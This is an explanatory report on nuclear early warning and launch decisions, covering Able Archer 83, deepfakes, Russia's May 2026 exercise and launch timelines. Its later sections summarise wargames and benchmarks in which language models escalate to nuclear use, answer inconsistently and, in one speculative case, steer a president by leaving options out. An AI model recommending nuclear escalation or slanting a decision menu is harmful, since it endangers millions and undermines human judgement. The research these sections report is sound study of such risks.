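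The Board found that the Soviet response was much larger than in previous years. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB offices in Western Europe to check for signs of an impending attack. But American intelligence detected no large-scale mobilisation, and the alert had apparently ended by 11 November. The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, although it found the depth of their worry hard to judge.

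In 1984, two American intelligence estimates concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of imminent war. A later study published by the CIA (1997) found that the Soviet leaders' fear was more likely genuine than part of a propaganda campaign.

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), rejects the idea that Able Archer nearly caused a war. He argues that RYAN was still a fledgling research project in 1983, and that its supposed link to the exercise rests on the testimony of one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Much of the later literature repeats that testimony, including the CIA study's account of Moscow's reaction to the exercise. Soviet memoirs treat the shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983 as the dangerous moment and do not mention Able Archer. Miles also cites an East German record of Andropov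 saying in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war".

The accounts of RYAN may partly describe different things. The KGB could have had a working model of the balance of power in 1979 but still have lacked, in 1983, a working system for turning agents' reports into a warning. It did not assemble a section of 50 officers to process those reports until around the winter after the exercise. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of 233 translated pages from East German intelligence files, also describes a joint effort, lasting until 1989, to develop the warning system.

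The behaviour of the Soviet air units is the strongest evidence of alarm, because it does not depend on Gordievsky's account. It suggests that some commanders took serious precautions, as one would expect from a military whose own plans assumed that NATO would use an exercise as cover for an attack. It does not show that the Politburo was close to ordering a first strike, or that RYAN caused the precautions. The Board said it was unclear how far the model influenced the Politburo, and some of the Board's evidence is still secret.

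Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The Board thought he had made the right decision, but on instinct, because nobody had told commanders what the Soviet behaviour might mean.

For such cases the Board recommended giving each explanation two weights, one for how likely it is and one for the harm done by wrongly rejecting it. Analysts might be 80 percent sure that Soviet fear was propaganda, but think that ignoring real fear would be 100 times as harmful as taking feigned fear seriously. The expected harm would then be 0.2 × 100 = 20 from ignoring the fear and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from taking it seriously. This calculation supports restraint only because the cautious step, leaving American forces as they were, was also a calming one. A Soviet planner who used the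 same method but thought that striking first was the cautious step could have decided to attack.

### How machine learning could repeat RYAN's faults

A modern program could process far more information than RYAN did, including satellite pictures, radio traffic, shipping records and millions of social media posts. But as with a missile-detection program, there would be no real cases to train it on. Its designers would have to use something else, such as conventional invasions or departures from routine, and assume that similar signs would indicate a coming nuclear attack. A program that flags unusual activity would probably have flagged Able Archer 83, because the exercise was unusual.

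Another danger is counting the same evidence several times. If five independent signs are each twice as likely before an attack as at other times, together they multiply the odds of an attack by 2⁵, or 32. But if all five come from one exercise, they may only double the odds. An exercise can produce a rise in radio traffic, a row of aircraft on a runway and thousands of worried posts online, and a program that treats these as independent signs will greatly overestimate the odds of an attack.

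Feedback could be harder to notice than it was in London in 1983, when the KGB's own officers could at least say that they didn't believe what they were sending. If a program directs satellites towards places it has already flagged as suspicious, it will collect more suspicious pictures from those places. An analyst who asks a language model to summarise the evidence that Russia is preparing to attack may get a fluent page that leaves out the evidence to the contrary.

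Machine learning could also correct some of RYAN's faults. A program could compare an exercise with twenty earlier ones and report how often the same signs had appeared without an attack following. It could track the number of bombers at an airfield from day to day, which would give analysts a record of normal behaviour. These uses are fairly safe because a person can check the count against the pictures. A single score for the danger of war, like RYAN's 45, would be much harder to check.

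### Fabricated audio and video

An opponent, or anyone else with a computer, can also fake the evidence. Deepfakes are recordings or images fabricated or altered with AI to look real. Erin Dumbacher argues in a *Foreign Affairs* article, presented in Bulgarian by the news site Dnes.bg, that deepfakes could contribute to a nuclear war even if people still make every launch decision.

She traces how information would reach the president. If American sensors indicated an attack, officials would try to confirm it with secret sources and unclassified ones, which might include foreign leaders' recent statements, foreign news and social media. Officers and political appointees would then choose what to pass on and how to present it. The president would have only minutes to decide and no legal duty to consult anyone. A convincing fake could enter at any of these steps, and might make a Russian missile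 test look like the start of an attack.

A fake would probably not start a war by itself, since satellites and radars would show no missiles. It would be more dangerous if it coincided with a false alarm. Suppose a sensor raises a false alarm about once in three years, and a forged speech raises officials' estimate of the chance of an attack that day from one in 10,000 to one in 100. They would then put the chance that an alarm was real at 91 percent instead of 9 percent, even though the sensor had not changed.

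Dumbacher gives examples of deepfakes that reached the public. One in 2022 showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and another in 2023 made people believe that Putin had announced full mobilisation. She adds that Donald Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes on social media. They therefore reach a president too, though reposting one does not prove that he believed it.

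There is better evidence that fakes can reach officials. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone posing as Ukraine's former foreign minister Dmytro Kuleba. Cardin became suspicious when the caller asked political questions, including one about firing long-range missiles into Russia. In July 2025 the State Department warned its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers and others.

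No fabricated recording is publicly known to have changed a decision about nuclear forces. The closest nuclear case, which did not involve AI, came in December 2016, when Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a made-up news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Asif had time to be corrected, which a president facing a missile alarm might not have.

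Dumbacher would keep AI out of nuclear early warning and command, and allow only verified, unaltered data into critical conferences. The second rule is sensible but hard to follow, because verifying a video can take longer than a missile's flight. Officials could at least refuse to count unverified material as confirmation of an alarm.

### Reading Russia's exercise of May 2026

On 19 May 2026 Russia suddenly announced a large nuclear exercise, which ran until 21 May. Russia said the exercise involved 64,000 troops, more than 200 missile launchers, more than 140 aircraft, 73 surface ships and 13 submarines, eight of them carrying strategic missiles. Schneider (2026), in *Russia's May 2026 Nuclear Exercise*, thinks the launcher figure most likely refers to ICBMs alone. If so, well over half of Russia's roughly 320 ICBMs took part.

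The exercise's date was a reason to look closely, because Russia normally holds its big strategic exercise in October or later. Schneider counts two earlier exceptions, one in May 2014, the year Russia first invaded Ukraine, and one in February 2022, a few days before the full-scale invasion. He argues that all three exercises were meant to intimidate NATO as well as to train troops.

In *Russia's Nuclear Signaling in 2026 and Implications for European Security*, Matlé and Rácz (2026) also interpret the exercise as a signal, because it began two days after hundreds of Ukrainian drones attacked Moscow. But 64,000 troops and a joint exercise with Belarus are difficult to organise in two days, so Russia may have planned the exercise earlier and made only the announcement at short notice. Matlé and Rácz allow for earlier planning in the case of the Sarmat missile test of 12 May, for which preparations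 were visible in March.

An observer could compare what Russia did with what it might have done before a real attack:

| Sign | Russia in May 2026 | What might have suggested preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Gave force numbers on the first day | Secrecy, or an exercise that continued past its announced end |
| Combat troops in Ukraine | Left them in place | Pulling them back from places a nuclear weapon might hit |
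| Nuclear warheads | Practised arming aircraft and loading launchers | Moving warheads to many units and leaving them there |
| Missile submarines | Used eight | Sending out every seaworthy boat and keeping it at sea |
| Leaders | Putin took part by video link | Officials and their families leaving Moscow |

The second row is the main reason Matlé and Rácz thought nuclear use in Ukraine was unlikely. They also noticed that the Black Sea Fleet, the Caspian Flotilla and the Southern military district took no part, apparently because the war left no forces to spare. But a missile strike on the United States would not require troops in Ukraine to move, so Washington would have learned more from watching the warheads, submarines and leaders.

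Warheads are the hardest of these to judge. Russian crews practised fitting "special" warheads to Kinzhal missiles on MiG-31 aircraft, and a Belarusian unit rehearsed receiving and loading nuclear warheads for Iskander missiles. From a distance, a dummy warhead may look much like a real one, as may have happened with Soviet observers of Able Archer. Live firings are easier to judge. Russia launched two strategic ballistic missiles, a Yars and a submarine-launched Sineva, rather than the more usual three. Satellites could soon show that neither was heading for the United States.

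Russia can also learn which signs analysts look for and deliberately show the reassuring ones. Signs that are risky to fake are therefore better evidence than an announcement. A country planning a nuclear strike would be reluctant to leave its submarines in port just to look peaceful, because it might lose them in the retaliation.

### Hotlines and launch notifications

Asking the other side what it is doing can settle some of these questions. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled. It carries written messages, which give leaders time to think and are harder to mistranslate than speech. The hotline is of little use if neither side realises that it has something to explain, and Chatham House notes that it went unused during the false alarm of September 1983 and Able Archer.

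In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the two presidents had a secure line between them but were not using it at the time.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle more routine messages. The two governments agreed in 1987 to create them, one at the State Department in Washington and one in Moscow, with staff on duty around the clock. Under a 1988 agreement, each side notifies the other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. The agreement did not cover the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, so Norway had to send its own notice.

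A 1989 agreement also requires 14 days' notice of major strategic exercises involving heavy bombers, but for only one exercise a year. Russia could therefore give notice of its autumn exercise and hold another in May without warning.

Neither agreement depended on New START, so both outlasted it. When Russia suspended that treaty in 2023, it said it would continue the launch notifications. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the two sides have sent every required notice since February 2026, because they do not normally publish them. Warnings to pilots are a partial substitute. Russia issued two in mid-April for the Sarmat test, but then postponed the launch at least twice.

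The system partly worked on 21 November 2024, when Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Peskov said that Russia's risk reduction centre had sent the United States an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received brief notice through the nuclear risk reduction channels. Peskov added that Russia was not obliged to give notice, because Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile and the 1988 agreement covers only longer-range ones. Schneider disputes the classification, arguing that Russia had declared the same missile as an ICBM under another name. If he is right, Russia arguably owed the United States 24 hours' notice.

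Thirty minutes' notice was still enough for American officers to learn why their satellites were about to detect a launch. The notice was useful even if they didn't trust Russia, because the missile's path would soon show whether it was heading for Ukraine. Notice of an exercise is harder to check this way, because an attacker could announce a real exercise and then use it as cover to begin an attack.

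Some proposals would give the two sides more information to check. In 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share early-warning data, but it never opened. It could have helped with a false alarm, because each side could have asked whether the other's sensors had detected the same launch. It would have been less useful in a real attack, because the attacker could have lied about what its sensors showed.

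The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project, which Murphy leads, addresses the more basic problem of keeping leaders in contact when ordinary networks fail. Leaders would use simple devices with an open design that every participating government could inspect. The system connecting the devices is meant to keep working through cyberattacks and nuclear explosions. Unlike the Washington–Moscow hotline, it could include more than two countries. If the messages carried digital signatures, which are codes that only the sender's device can produce, the recipient could also tell a real message from a forged one. A signature would show which device had sent a promise not to attack, but the recipient would still have to decide whether to believe the promise.

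## Choosing a response in the time available

Once officers report that an attack looks real, a leader has two main choices. The leader can launch on warning, firing missiles before the incoming warheads can destroy them, or ride out the attack and then retaliate with whatever weapons survive.

A country that waits to confirm an attack before launching could lose the weapons and command network it needs to respond. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) describes the American silo missiles, the bombers in peacetime and the command network as acutely vulnerable. An attacker who expects to hit empty silos also has less reason to strike. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that the science adviser Richard Garwin defended launching on warning as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan official, attacked it in the *Washington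 Post*.

A leader who fires only after warheads have landed can't start a nuclear war over a false alarm from a faulty chip or a patch of sunlight. Waiting also removes the need to decide before the warheads land. Blair writes that, in theory, a decision to retaliate could take days or weeks, and submarines can wait months for an order. But waiting is an option only for a country whose weapons and command links would survive the attack.

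### Why Soviet forces planned to wait

Russian has a separate term for each of three kinds of retaliation, and writers often use the middle one when they mean launch on warning:

| Russian term | English equivalent | When the missiles leave |
|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | Launch on warning | Before any warhead lands |
| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | Launch from under attack | After the first explosions, while more warheads are on their way |
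| *Otvetnyy udar* | Retaliation after ride-out | After the attack has landed |

These definitions come from Khromov's notes on the 2001 chapter, which Podvig published on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Podvig concedes that the chapter borrowed its terms from the American debate. Khromov says that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning and that the rule about waiting for nuclear explosions applied even to the middle option.

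By this account, ride-out became the main plan in the early 1970s, after a dispute over strategy known as the "small civil war". Podvig thinks there may have been no fixed plan before then, and that some 1960s scenarios may have allowed for a first strike. Once planners compared their options systematically, they quickly dropped the first strike because the Soviet Union never had the forces for one. They preferred ride-out to launch from under attack because it gave leaders more time and was less technically demanding.

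Launch from under attack became a serious option only in the 1980s. Soviet engineers hardened a new version of the SS-18, from its electronics to its body, so it could fly through a mushroom cloud. Khromov said this programme cost as much as building the hardened silos had a decade earlier.

That expense is the best support for his account because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of the procedures. A government that expected to launch all its missiles before the first explosion would have had much less reason to pay for it. The archives also support his account. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) found that American analysts had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet silos, and that the documents strongly suggest strategies based on retaliation.

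According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the Soviet military's models were defensive and assumed that NATO would strike first, but the leadership did not rule out pre-emption. So there is good evidence of what the designers built the forces to do, but weaker evidence of what a frightened general secretary would have done.

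### What the two governments say now

Podvig says "we don't really know" whether Russia has a launch-on-warning option today. He thinks a scenario Putin described in an interview, in which the attackers "will simply perish", looks like launch on warning, but he is somewhat skeptical of it. Russia has spent heavily on radars and satellites, but because of geography they still can't give its leaders enough time to decide. In September 2026 Podvig still saw no sign that the basic principles of Russian command and control had changed.

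Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. It sets the conditions for moving to nuclear use, according to both the Russian Foreign Ministry's official English text, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), and a translation by the US Naval War College's Russia Maritime Studies Institute, *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024). One condition, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, is "reliable information on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies.

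That clause permits a launch without fixing its timing. A president could comply with it either by firing on warning or by issuing the preliminary command and then waiting for explosions. Governments also have a motive to exaggerate how quickly they would launch. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that public nuclear statements systematically overstate the willingness to use the weapons, because deterrence depends on the other side believing the threat. The doctrine is therefore weak evidence that Russia no longer plans to wait for explosions.

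American policy has been deliberately ambiguous. Under a Cold War text quoted by the National Security Archive, the United States was not "to rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but was to keep Soviet planners very unsure how it would respond. Military planners considered it "wholly unacceptable" to base strategy on retaliating after absorbing a Soviet attack, according to another National Security Archive collection. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said official policy assumed that the country could accept the first wave of an attack, but "at the operational level it was never accepted".

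The current American policy is called Launch Under Attack. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, defines it as the option to fire American ICBMs after Russia has launched but before the Russian warheads destroy their targets. Despite its name, this is launch on warning, not Khromov's middle option. President Obama told the Pentagon to rely on it less and to find more time for decisions. Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still featured "jamming", or pressing the president to authorise retaliation quickly.

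### Counting the minutes

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline for a Russian attack with land-based missiles. The first warheads land 27 minutes after launch. The table lists every step needed to launch all the American silo missiles by then, except the president's own thinking. The time savings in the last column are rough estimates.

| Step | Minutes | What software could save |
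|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | Almost nothing |
| Warning teams report how confident they are | 3 | One or two minutes |
| Staff notify the president and connect the advisers | 5 | Little, since the delay is in reaching people |
| The head of Strategic Command explains the threat and the options | 1 | Almost nothing |
| The president gives the order and proves their identity | 1 | Nothing |
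| The Pentagon writes and sends the order | 2 | Perhaps a minute |
| Crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles | 2 | Perhaps a minute, by removing human checks |
| The missiles leave their silos | 5 | Nothing |
| Total | 20 | Perhaps three or four minutes |

The president gets the remaining 27 − 20 = 7 minutes. Blair's timeline doesn't cover submarine-launched missiles, but the same subtraction works for their shorter flights. The last column below covers a leader who only has to decide whether to give a Russian-style preliminary command, which skips the last four steps. It uses American durations for Russian procedures and leaves out the time needed to send the command.

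| First impact after launch | Minutes to decide on a launch order | Minutes to decide on a preliminary command |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes, land-based missile | 7 | 17 |
| 25 minutes, distant submarine | 5 | 15 |
| 15 minutes, nearby submarine | None | 5 |

In the 15-minute case, even if the president decided instantly, the first American missile would leave its silo just as the first warhead arrived. Russia has to plan for flights that short, so a step it can take in time without firing anything suits it well.

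Other estimates give the president less than seven minutes to decide. Lewis allows two or three minutes at best, and Blair's 2018 article gives six minutes or less, after a briefing that may last 30 seconds. According to the same article, as many as 400 missiles could leave within five minutes of the president's order, whereas the 2019 timeline allots ten minutes for this step. If the launch took only five, the president would have 12 minutes instead of seven.

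The timing of the radars matters more than any of these differences. They confirm the attack 10 to 15 minutes after launch, while the president is deliberating. A president who waits for both kinds of sensor to confirm the attack therefore has two to seven minutes left, and the low end is close to Lewis's figure.

Minutes saved after the president's decision would be more useful than minutes saved before it. Faster assessment would let the president start deliberating earlier, but the radars would still have to wait for the missiles to rise above the horizon, so the president would have only satellite data during the extra time. If the steps after the decision were faster, the president could deliberate longer with the radar data in hand. But those steps include the checks that catch a wrong order. Blair writes that he personally knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly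 sent out a practice launch order as a real one.

The seven-minute deadline exists mainly to save the warheads in silos, about 400 of the roughly 1,670 deployed, and to get the order out before the command network is damaged. In the 2019 timeline, American submarines don't begin firing until 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when Russian warheads have already landed, and bombers don't release their weapons for eight to 12 hours.

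### Would the saved minutes reach the president?

Supporters of AI in nuclear command often say that it would give leaders more time. Critics reply that military planners or the opponent would use up the time saved. If software cut three minutes from the American process, the president could think for ten minutes instead of seven. But planners could keep the president's time at seven minutes and use the other three as a safety margin for the missiles, or an opponent could move its submarines closer so that their missiles arrived three minutes sooner.

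The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, which is meant to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, uses AI to sort incoming data and speed up commanders' decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. A quicker process could still leave a president more time, but that isn't the strategy's stated purpose.

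The historical record mostly favours the reply. Early-warning satellites gave the United States more minutes in the 1970s, but they also made launch on warning possible, which created a new deadline. Blair also describes a drawback of alerting the president earlier, which is that the president has more time but worse information. During the Cold War, officials did not notify the president even of close calls. By 2018, missile launches had become more numerous and harder to judge, so officials had notified presidents of ambiguous threats on several occasions.

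The Soviet case shows that this outcome isn't inevitable. The Soviet Union used the minutes between warning and impact to prepare its forces, and postponed the decision to fire until after the explosions. A rule could reserve the minutes saved by software for the leader, for example by forbidding a launch order until the radars had confirmed the attack. Even then, three extra minutes would be useful but small compared with the hours available to a president who is willing to ride out the attack.

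### Software that advises

Decision-support software would help with the briefing and deliberation. It could summarise sensor data and intelligence, propose responses, and estimate how many people each response would kill and how many weapons it would destroy.

People do these jobs now. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes an emergency conference in which advisers give the president an assessment of the attack and the head of Strategic Command explains the options. A military aide carries a one-page picture of the main options. In Blair's timeline, the commander takes about a minute to cover the threat, the options, their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia) and a recommendation.

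Presidents already choose from options that other people wrote, and even without AI, those options can influence their choice. Butler said that the military had built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

Software could write a new menu during the crisis, too fast for anyone to review it. The president would still make the decision, but the software would have chosen which options and consequences the president compared. It might leave out the option of waiting, or put it last. It might count deaths from blast but not from fire and fallout, which would make every strike look less deadly. Or it might report that launching now would save 400 warheads without mentioning the chance that the alarm was false, which was 9 percent in the earlier example of a single alarm in a severe crisis.

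An AI's predictions of the enemy's reaction can also steer a president's choice. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a wargame about NATO's defence of the Arctic, found that AI-generated adversaries behaved in a highly rationalised way that could understate leaders' psychology, regime incentives and political volatility. A president who relied on such a model to predict Moscow's next move might expect the Kremlin to be more predictable than it is. Automation bias would make the advice harder to resist, particularly when the president has seven minutes to decide.

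### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have put language models in invented crises to see what the models would recommend. Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played government decision-makers in a simulated world with cyberattacks and invasions. All of them escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Those models are now obsolete, but Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer ones in 2025.

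*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in games loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

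| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves.

The effect of a deadline is the result most relevant to launch on warning. In open-ended scenarios, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games and lost every contest with another model. In scenarios with a time limit, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of its contests. A developer who had tested it only without a time limit would have thought it almost too cautious. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

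Several features of the game pushed the numbers up. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* focuses on a rule that simulated accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and none could become less severe. These accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars, both by GPT-5.2. Gemini chose the third deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's games ended immediately, so the model could not explain the accidents. Payne reports them, but elsewhere counts GPT-5.2 among the models "willing" to wage all-out war.

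The critique is right about the all-out wars. It weakens the finding on tactical weapons less, because that finding rests on many more actions, although Payne's totals for tactical weapons also include accidental steps.

Counting the games that included nuclear use also makes such use look more routine than it was. Panda and Reddie cite tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. An average game had about 16 turns and so about 31 actions. If each action had an independent 9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one per game would be 1 − 0.91³¹, or about 95 percent. The 95 percent figure is therefore consistent with most actions being non-nuclear.

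The roles assigned in the briefings may also account for some of the personality Payne found. He calls Gemini "The Madman" because it described unpredictability as a tool, but the briefings had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. One of the passages he quotes to illustrate Gemini's style comes, according to its own footnote, from a game between two copies of Claude.

### One question at a time

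Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used multiple-choice questions instead of a long game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country in charge and adding sentences. They gave each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

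In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the two nuclear options together made up between 8 percent of responses for ERNIE and 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

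The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others:

| | All five runs agree | Some runs nuclear, some not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and left the models' normal randomness on, so both could have contributed to the disagreement. An officer in a crisis would probably ask only once. If a model recommended a nuclear threat one time in five, that officer would have an 80 percent chance of not seeing the recommendation. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

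Changing which country was making the decision had a larger effect than changing the wording. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. These differences may reflect the states' different nuclear strategies rather than prejudice. In one check, a quarter of the responses about China mentioned its no-first-use policy. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic strike increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

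*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English.

A fixed list of options can exclude answers that models would otherwise give. In a rerun of a small sample of the escalation questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. In those responses, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, which a president reading a list of five choices would not have seen.

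### From a simulation to a command post

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. In the benchmark, it chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of responses. Payne's deadline games lasted about 11 turns, so a 2 percent chance per turn would have led to nuclear use in about 20 percent of them, but it occurred in all of them. The accident rule explains some of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the contest itself, which had an opponent, a memory of earlier moves and a winner. A single number for how dangerous a model is therefore means little without a description of the test.

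Panda and Reddie offer a plausible reason why models escalate so readily. Models learned from the available writing on nuclear strategy, in which the classic books are about threats and resolve and far less covers how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. They admit that this explanation is uncertain, since nobody can trace a model's answer back to the texts behind it. They also argue that games between models produce data about models, not about how people behave in a crisis.

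Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios as the models, so their results can't show whether a model is more aggressive than the officials it would advise. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. But Jensen and colleagues note that Lamparth and colleagues' game had no nuclear options.

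These experiments are good at exposing faults. If a model changes its recommendation when an officer repeats the question, that is a fault whichever recommendation is right. The experiments can't give the probability that a model would contribute to a real nuclear launch, because a military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and its advice would pass through other people before reaching the president. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing such systems as configured, collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios, and studying whether a model's tendencies change what its users decide. For launch on warning, researchers could give officers the same sensor data and the same seven minutes, let half of them consult a model, and count how many in each group chose to wait.

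## Arranging retaliation in case the leaders are dead

A president willing to ride out an attack has hours to decide, but only if the president survives it. A decapitation attack is meant to kill the leaders, or cut them off, before they can order retaliation. If only the leaders can give the order, killing a handful of people might prevent the launch of hundreds of surviving missiles. Letting others give it too forces the attacker to kill or cut off all of them, but it also adds people who could misread the situation or act without cause.

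Letting more people order a launch makes retaliation more likely after an attack, but it also raises the risk of a wrongful launch. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with this authority has a 30 percent chance of surviving an attack and staying in contact with the forces. With one such person, the attacker has a 70 percent chance of preventing retaliation. With ten, the chance is 0.7¹⁰, or under 3 percent. But if each person also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly ordering a launch during a crisis, going from one person to ten would raise the total risk from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. Governments try to limit that risk by attaching conditions to the deputies' authority. The United States relied mostly on commanders to judge whether the conditions were met, while Soviet designers wanted equipment to check them.

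### American commanders, aircraft and successors

On 22 May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first. The Pentagon took until 1959 to finish the detailed instructions, which the National Security Archive has since published in declassified form. A commander could act if an attack left no time for a decision by the president or a successor. Eisenhower wanted commanders to be able to respond if the first bombs destroyed Washington or its communications, but they had to judge for themselves whether that had happened.

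McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy in a memo of 30 January 1961 that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. This could therefore happen if communications failed, even if the president was still alive.

In October 1968, Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, reviewed instructions, code-named Furtherance, for surviving officers to follow if the president was dead or missing. Notes of a White House meeting describe the instructions as ordering a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked or the attack was conventional. Johnson approved changes that limited the response to the attacking country and ruled out a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Whether any American commander has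 the authority to retaliate in that situation today is secret.

Strategic Air Command also kept an airborne command post, one of its Looking Glass aircraft, in flight at all times from February 1961 to July 1990. A general on board could take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters in Nebraska. This preserved a way to send orders to the missiles, but someone still needed the authority to give them.

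Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Missile Forces, told an American interviewer in 1992 that he had seen flying command centres as one sign of a coming American attack. According to the interview summary in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), he said the centres used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands. He called them "L-492", and may have confused them with system 494L, a set of American rockets that could broadcast a recorded message to launch crews.

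The third American answer is legal succession. Under a 1947 law, the presidency passes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and cabinet members in a fixed order. One cabinet member stays away from events such as the State of the Union address so that a single attack can't kill the whole line. Succession keeps the decision on whether to retaliate with a civilian, but officers would have to find the highest-ranking survivor, confirm that person's identity and explain the options, possibly while someone else also believed they were president.

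Russia also has a succession rule, under which the prime minister takes over if the president dies. But the prime minister is not one of the three officials with a Cheget terminal, so the lawful successor might survive without the equipment to give an order.

### The Russian procedure

Western writers usually call the Russian arrangements the Dead Hand, and often use the name as a synonym for Perimeter. Podvig distinguishes the Dead Hand, a general approach to command that lets the forces retaliate after losing their leaders, from Perimeter, the system of command missiles, which is only one of several channels for delivering the order.

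The Soviet government commissioned the command missile in 1974 from a design bureau in Dnipropetrovsk, according to the Russian news outlet RBC. In a 1984 test, a command missile took off from near Polotsk, in Belarus, and transmitted a launch order to an SS-18 at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 launched, and its warhead hit the test range in Kamchatka. Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985. The United States learned of the test from the two launches, which came 40 minutes apart, but the system became widely known only in 1993. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, confirmed its existence in 2011, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

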